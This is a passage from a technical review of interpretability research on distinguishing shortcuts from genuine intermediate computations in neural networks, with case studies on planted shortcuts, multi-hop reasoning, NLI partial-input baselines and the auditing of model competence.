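Going straight from x to the answer is not necessarily a defect. A model that has memorised 1942 as the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* does not rely on a regularity that might fail. The same is true of a person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in a capital city without first thinking of France. A model that guessed the year from the age of the film would be using a shortcut, because directors working in the same period tend to be similar in age. Neither memorising nor guessing the year requires the director's name, so both could leave a direct signature. Testing the model on films by unusually young or old directors would distinguish the two.

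Even sound recall covers only what the model has memorised. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found that models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely answered the combined question for people in a held-out group. Recall may be enough if the task covers only familiar combinations of facts, but it falls short if the intended solution has to work for new ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether examples with a compositional signature generalise better, which would be the most useful thing to know next.

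### Assigning different causal models to different inputs

If a network's method varies with the input, the description of that method should vary too. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) starts from the problem of how to interpret a swap that succeeds 70% of the time. The hypothesised algorithm might be mostly right on every input, or right on some inputs and badly wrong on others.

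GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. If the network uses this algorithm, replacing the first partial sum in the base input, 4 + 2 + 8, with the one from the source input, 3 + 9 + 7, should change the answer from 14 to 12 + 8 = 20. Other candidates add a different pair first, or keep one number separate. A trivial candidate includes only the total, so it doesn't explain how the network computes it.

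The method assigns inputs to candidates as follows:

1. For each candidate, swap values between every pair of inputs in both directions. Score the pair 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. For each candidate, build a group of inputs, starting with those that succeed most often. Stop before the average score within the group falls below a chosen threshold.
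3. Give the largest group to its candidate, set those inputs aside, and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign whatever is left to the trivial candidate.

The threshold sets how faithful the account is, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy. The account's coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call strength, is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial candidate. A stricter threshold generally lowers coverage. Assigning every input to the trivial candidate would make the account perfectly faithful but uninformative.

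In the addition network, the three numbers were separate up to layer 4 and fully summed by layer 11. Between those layers, no informative candidate fitted all inputs. At layer 7, combinations of candidates covered more inputs than any single candidate when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, combinations had no advantage because a single candidate could cover all inputs. The gain was larger on a second task, evaluating short logical expressions. With a threshold of 1, single candidates covered at most about half of the inputs, while the best combination covered 88%.

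These groups need not correspond to different algorithms. At a given layer, the network may have added the first two numbers on some inputs but not yet on others. As in the price-range study, all the candidates were correct ways to solve the task, so the comparison did not test for a shortcut.

An incomplete hypothesis can produce separate groups too. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute

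y = (a and b) or c

where a, b and c are each true half the time. They deliberately tested a poor hypothesis, that a certain part of the activity held the final answer y, and 78% of swaps agreed with it. The inputs then fell into two groups, according to whether "a and b" was true. Swaps within a group nearly always succeeded, and swaps between groups often failed.

Suppose that part of the activity holds only c. A swap then combines the source's c with the base's "a and b". The result differs from the source's y only if the source's c is false and the two inputs differ on "a and b", which happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, of random pairs. The hypothesis would succeed 81% of the time, close to the observed figure, even though the activity never holds y. The network also wouldn't have to switch methods. It could apply one formula to every input, with c as an intermediate value that happens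 to equal the answer whenever "a and b" is false.

The groups are a starting point for finding what the hypothesis left out. Here they suggested that "a and b" was a missing variable, and the researchers then located it in the network. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which guards against groups that only reflect chance patterns in one sample.

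### The actor-name study

A planted shortcut makes it easier to tell which inputs use which route. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to judge whether short extracts from film reviews were positive or negative. They inserted one of two actors' names in about 0.3% of the training reviews. The "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones. They then tested the model on each review with its original name and with each of the planted names.

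| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name conflicted with the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. An ordinary test would hardly show this, because if the names were as rare there as in training, the overall score would fall by only 0.1 points even if every name conflicted with its review. The model still correctly classified more than half of the positive reviews that named the bad actor, so the name did not always decide its answer. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the name nearly always decided the answer.

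By patching individual routes, the researchers identified a few attention heads in the last two layers, chiefly head 2 of layer 11, that attend to the name and add to the score of the associated label. These heads use information that early MLPs attach to the name. In GPT-2, activity at each position can reflect only the text up to that point, so the information the heads get from the name cannot reflect anything the reviewer writes afterwards. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, although the heads affect the label's score only near the end of processing.

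Switching these heads off reduced the average fall from 30 points to 6. With the original names, accuracy changed by less than one point.

| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −8.3 | −0.3 | +18.5 |
| Negative | +30.2 | +0.6 | −13.9 |

Removing a vote would raise accuracy where the vote was wrong, lower it where the vote was right, and leave it unchanged where there was no planted name to vote on. This is a clearer case of voting than the BERT head described earlier, though the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. The heads account for only part of the shortcut's effect. Copying their route from a run with the bad actor into a run with a neutral name reproduced only 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews, and with the heads off, the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Other heads may produce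 the rest of the effect, or may have compensated for the ones removed.

### Copying and algebra in one network

The actor's name has no bearing on a film's quality, but the easier route in the networks of *In-Context Algebra* is usually sound. Each input lists facts such as "kc = f", meaning that combining k with c gives f. The letters' meanings change between inputs, so the network has to complete the last fact using the others in the list.

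The model can often answer by copying. If "kc = f" has already appeared, the answer to a second "kc =" is f. Copying from the same fact or its reverse, "ck = f", could answer about 90% of inputs when the list had 200 facts, and 45% when it had 50. One attention head (layer 3, head 6) does most of this copying.

An average score on long lists would therefore mainly measure copying, and a network that could do nothing else might still look competent. When the researchers removed both the fact and its reverse, however, the main network remained nearly perfect given a long enough list. They found two other methods that it uses:

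- Some elements leave others unchanged. If "dc = c" has appeared, d is such an element, so "dp" must be p.
- Combining x with two different elements never gives the same result. If "xb = g" has appeared, g cannot be the answer to "xy =", and the network can eliminate answers in this way until one is left.

The model was right on at least 97% of 50-fact inputs designed for either method, but on only about 60% of inputs that required chaining several facts together.

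Copying becomes a shortcut when the list contains an error. When the researchers inserted a false "kc = j" beside the true "kc = f", the copying head promoted both j and f. Reversing a fact can also give a wrong answer, because ck and kc differ in some of the algebraic systems. More than 97% of the time, the head promotes whatever it attends to, whether or not it is correct.

The same head, head 6, also takes part in the algebra. When the unfinished fact is "dp =" and the list shows that d leaves other elements unchanged, another head raises the scores of both d and p. Head 6 then lowers the score of d, which leaves p. An investigator who had labelled head 6 a copying head and removed it to force the network to reason would have damaged the reasoning too.

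## How audits misjudge competence when they confuse the two

Mislabelling a component can spoil an audit of what a model can reliably do. An auditor who mistakes a helper for a shortcut underrates the model, and one who makes the opposite mistake overrates it. Auditors also err if they assume that a model uses a shortcut because its training data permit one.

| What the auditor observes | What the auditor concludes | Where the inference fails |
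|---|---|---|
| Changing the simple result changes the answer | It is a shortcut | A helper also affects the answer. The auditor has not checked whether the answer depends on anything else. |
| A probe finds an intermediate result | It is a helper | The model may not use the result, or the result may determine the answer alone. |
| A model that sees only half of each input does well | A model that sees the whole input ignores the other half | Both methods fit the data, and training could have produced either. |

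### Two-step questions and direct associations

Completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" seems to require two steps: finding the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the steps separately. It first tested whether describing Wonder indirectly made the model recall him internally, then whether increasing this recall made the model better at using its stored information about him. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second, and only the first step improved with model size. An auditor who looked only for the intermediate name would conclude that larger models were getting better at the whole task.

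A model can also skip the intermediate step if its training text links the subject directly to the answer. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly guess the United States simply because she is American.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, that scores on two-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three when an evaluation removed such direct associations, and conclude that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. The drop shows that ordinary scores overstate how often models combine facts. But memorised answers can still be sound, and about a third of the original score remained. The evaluation also has to check that the model knows each fact separately, because the remaining questions may just be more obscure.

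In the same evaluation, the model internally represented the intermediate entity when it reasoned in two steps, but not when it used a direct association. A missing intermediate representation was therefore a useful warning that the model may have skipped the two-step reasoning.

Later results on models with up to 8 billion parameters are mixed. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found that three such models, including Qwen3-8B, combined facts they already knew just over half of the time without writing out any steps. The questions were about real entities, so the models may have answered some of them by association. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the necessary facts in the prompt: three people's birth years, and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. The best models, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with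 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models are small by late-2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

A model given internal steps may not use them to reason. Chain-of-continuous-thought models pass internal activity forward as "latent tokens" instead of writing their reasoning in words. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained such models on multi-step questions with a cue to the right answer planted in the accompanying text. Their accuracy was nearly 100% when the cue favoured the right answer, 13% when there was no cue, and almost zero when it favoured a wrong answer. Models trained without the cue scored slightly above 60% whichever answer the cue favoured. An auditor who tested only on data like the training set would have rated the models trained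 with the cue above the others, even though they had learned less about solving the questions.

### Failures with the later computation intact

Researchers can exclude memorised associations by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including GPT-4o, about 693 fictional people, their spouses and the spouses' birth cities. For 450 of these people, training also included questions that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, the models recalled the separate facts and answered the combined questions well when they could write out the steps, but scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

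These models can sometimes combine facts internally, although it would be easy to conclude that they cannot. When the researchers taught Llama 3 (8B) invented facts that led to real entities, such as a fictional woman's favourite programming language being Scala, it answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out steps. It could answer about 65% of the questions about the real entities alone. No text had linked the fictional people to the answers, so the model must have combined the facts. Balesni and his co-authors warn against both "spurious successes", which come from memorisation or shortcuts, and "spurious failures", which come from artificial experiments.

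Shi's results help explain some of these failures. Suppose a model learns by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It can state the new citizenship, but often can't name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 30% on 213 questions of this type. In 25% to 56% of the errors, depending on the model and training method, the model answered with the intermediate entity, here "Japan". In these cases, the simple result seems to have replaced the full computation.

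Shi tested this by taking the original model's activity on reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence and using it to replace the activity at the end of the phrase that describes the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The second step worked once it received a usable input, so an auditor who had judged the model incapable of it would have underrated the model. This explanation covers intermediate entities that the model already knew, and may not apply when every fact is invented.

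The permutation models that use parity as a helper invite the same mistake on sequences slightly too long for them.

### The partial-input study

Auditors sometimes look only at the training data and conclude that a model uses a shortcut. In the standard entailment task, a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues in their wording, so a model that never sees the premise can often guess the label. Many researchers took this as a reason to doubt models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis.

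In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference with RoBERTa. They used SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs, and a related task in which the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

| Model | Entailment (SNLI) | More or less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the last sentence | 70% | 65% |
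| Sees everything | 91% | 82% |

The researchers then chose examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model got right, and edited the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

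There were 600 edited examples, half from each task. On the second task, RoBERTa got about 75% right in both directions. On SNLI, the result depended on how the label had changed:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Implies | Neutral | 76% |
| Implies | Contradicts | 76% |
| Neutral | Implies | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradicts | 78% |
| Contradicts | Implies | 90% |
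| Contradicts | Neutral | 78% |

The word-counting model received the full input but scored only 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others, so the examples were not easy to solve from individual words. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, even though its training data would have let the model do fairly well without it.

The "they don't" in the paper's title is still too strong. RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test, and sometimes still gave the old label high confidence. The edited examples may have been harder, but Srikanth and Rudinger themselves attribute a small group of these errors to clues that overrode the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes rely on part of the input, depending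 on the task and the data.

A model that uses the premise may still rely on other shortcuts. The crude rules that HANS tests for compare the premise with the hypothesis, so a model that follows them could do well on the edited premises and badly on HANS.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how it shows in behaviour on a particular occasion. A student may pass a test by cheating, or fail it through nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question a model's successes but too often accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

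*Auxiliary oversight* is the mistake of overlooking factors outside the capacity under test that can make a competent model fail. The test may demand an unrelated skill. For example, language models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is more grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to each. A model may also fail because it needs more computation. One experimental network had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars: "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big." It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

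The third factor is interference between mechanisms. Small networks that learn modular addition can develop a general method while memorised answers still lower their test scores. Model V would be similar if its quick rule outweighed its full computation. It would then give the same answers as S, even though the full computation was still running.

Whether this version of V is competent depends on what counts as ideal conditions. It would give users the same wrong answers as S, but weakening one route could restore its ability, whereas S has no ability to restore. An auditor should therefore state which prompts, how much computation and what changes to the model the judgement allows.

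A second mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a successful method because it differs from the human one. A network can add numbers by an unfamiliar method and still be competent, provided that the method, unlike a table of memorised sums, works on new numbers. For example, the permutation models that never compute parity separately usually handle longer sequences than the models that do.

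They also warn against careless claims of success, since researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to a network's behaviour and might then read a human-like method into it. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) suggests a definition of competence that guards against this by requiring that the properties relevant to the task cause the performance and that other properties do not affect it. S would fail because k has no effect on its answers.

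### If only behaviour matters

A buyer might reply that the mechanism doesn't matter, because two models are equally useful if they give the same answers on every input the buyer needs, as S and H do when k is always 0. Behavioural tests also avoid the errors that hidden pathways and self-repair can cause in causal tests. HANS and the edited premises revealed important differences without access to the models' internals.

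This is a strong argument when the auditor can test the whole required range or sample from it fairly. If a network makes no errors on a thousand random inputs, an error rate above 0.3% is unlikely, but only for the same mix of inputs. In practice the mix often changes, and nobody can test every input. Knowing the mechanism helps the auditor choose which inputs to test and predict behaviour on the rest. So the two sides can agree that behaviour over the required range is what matters, and disagree only about how to determine it.

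### Interpretation as evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying a model's mechanism should be part of evaluating it. But it accepts a claim about the mechanism as evaluation only if the claim is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

To make the claim that parity is a helper falsifiable, the investigator must name a swap that could refute it. For instance, if the base has k = 1 and the swap changes only the parity, the answer must keep k = 1. To be reproducible, the result must hold on other samples and when the inputs change. The claim is predictive if it correctly forecasts behaviour on inputs the investigator has not yet tried.

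Lee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose a masculine word for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either profession or gender. Only a neuron that represents profession would show that the model infers gender from profession. To tell which it represents, the investigator needs conflict inputs, in which a doctor is not male or a man is not a doctor.

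They also rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (split activity into many features) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks (answer through concepts chosen by experts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings summarise an argument rather than an experiment, and at least one seems too harsh. A prediction can succeed without a correct account of the cause: in the parenthesis study, certain attention patterns helped predict which networks would apply the nesting rule, even though some of the heads with these patterns interfered with it.

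### The AIMO challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction competition based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and their systems must predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of those versions, and "robust" otherwise.

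Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate new versions with known answers. In one geometry problem, the program takes the lengths of a triangle's sides and returns the new answer. The organisers plan to use 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight leading models. One track covers models of all sizes and another those below 10 billion parameters.

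The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on its internal activity predicted the label with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the probe may do no better than guessing.

On its *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, the Fields Model Initiative asks whether a method can tell which AI "truly understands the problem", but the challenge's label only measures robustness to the changes tested. A model could use the right method and fail because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, and a shortcut could still give correct answers after every change tested. Entrants are scored on their predictions and don't have to identify a mechanism, so a system that only measured confidence could win. The organisers also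 leave out cases without a clear label, which an auditor would still have to judge. A high score would be good evidence that a method predicts robustness, but the entrant would still need causal tests to show why.

### From results to a verdict

The table below combines the tests. In it, "later computation" means the whole step that combines the simple result with the rest and selects an answer. Removing only the rest would not distinguish H from V, because with k held at 0 both would answer (p, 0).

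| Simple result decodable? | Swap of the simple result on conflict inputs | Effect of removing the later computation | Off-distribution score on conflict inputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Answer combines the source's simple result with the rest of the base | Model guesses | High | Helper |
| Usually | As above, within the training range | Model guesses | Low, though the simple result is still right | Helper whose later computation fails off-distribution |
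| Usually | Shortcut's answer for the source | No change | Low, mostly the shortcut's answers | Shortcut |
| Yes | No change, even after swapping every copy | Any | Any | Unused |
| Usually | Combined answer on some inputs, shortcut's answer on others | Accuracy falls only on some inputs | Depends on the mix of inputs | Mixed, by input |
| Usually | Combined answer | Model gives the shortcut's answer | High | Mixed, by voting |
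| Yes | Not tested, or both accounts predict the same answer | Not tested, or no change | Any | Undecided |
| No | No change | Any | Any | Undecided, since the value may be elsewhere |

The first column hardly varies, so probing cannot distinguish between these verdicts. The question also remains open if the results conflict, which may indicate a missed backup, or if a swap works only along one unusual direction, which may indicate a hidden pathway.

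### What each verdict means for repair

Deleting a sub-computation that feeds the full solution can destroy the ability that depends on it. For example, randomising parity in H halves H's accuracy, even though parity alone is not enough to solve the task. The better repair depends on whether the fault is in the sub-computation or in what follows it.

In Shi's models, the intermediate value had the wrong form. Shi fine-tuned with an added term that pulled the activity for "the country of citizenship of" a person towards the original model's activity on reading the new country's name. A second term kept the activity for other people unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to 71%, and the model retained more of its other knowledge than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

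The small transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts had the opposite fault. They computed the intermediate value correctly, but their upper layers could not use it for the second step. One successful repair was to share parameters between the lower and upper layers and run them twice, so that both steps used the same weights.

If an audit finds a shortcut, deleting it removes a source of errors but does not create the missing computation. The model needs training examples on which the shortcut fails, and then a test on new kinds of conflict inputs. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* shows why that test matters. Adding combined facts about some people to the training data raised a small model's accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. In one version, accuracy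 on single facts about the other people also fell to 40%, from over 90% without the added data.

An unused value, like the quotient in the base-digit networks, needs no repair because editing it would not change the answer. Monitoring it would give false reassurance.

In a mixed model, the investigator aims to weaken the shortcut's route and leave the full computation alone. Switching off a few heads did this fairly well for the planted actors' names. But a component may have other uses, like the copying head that also takes part in algebra, so the investigator should test those uses before and after the change. If the verdict is still undecided, it is safer to leave the model unaltered and limit its use to the tested range until someone has run the missing test.
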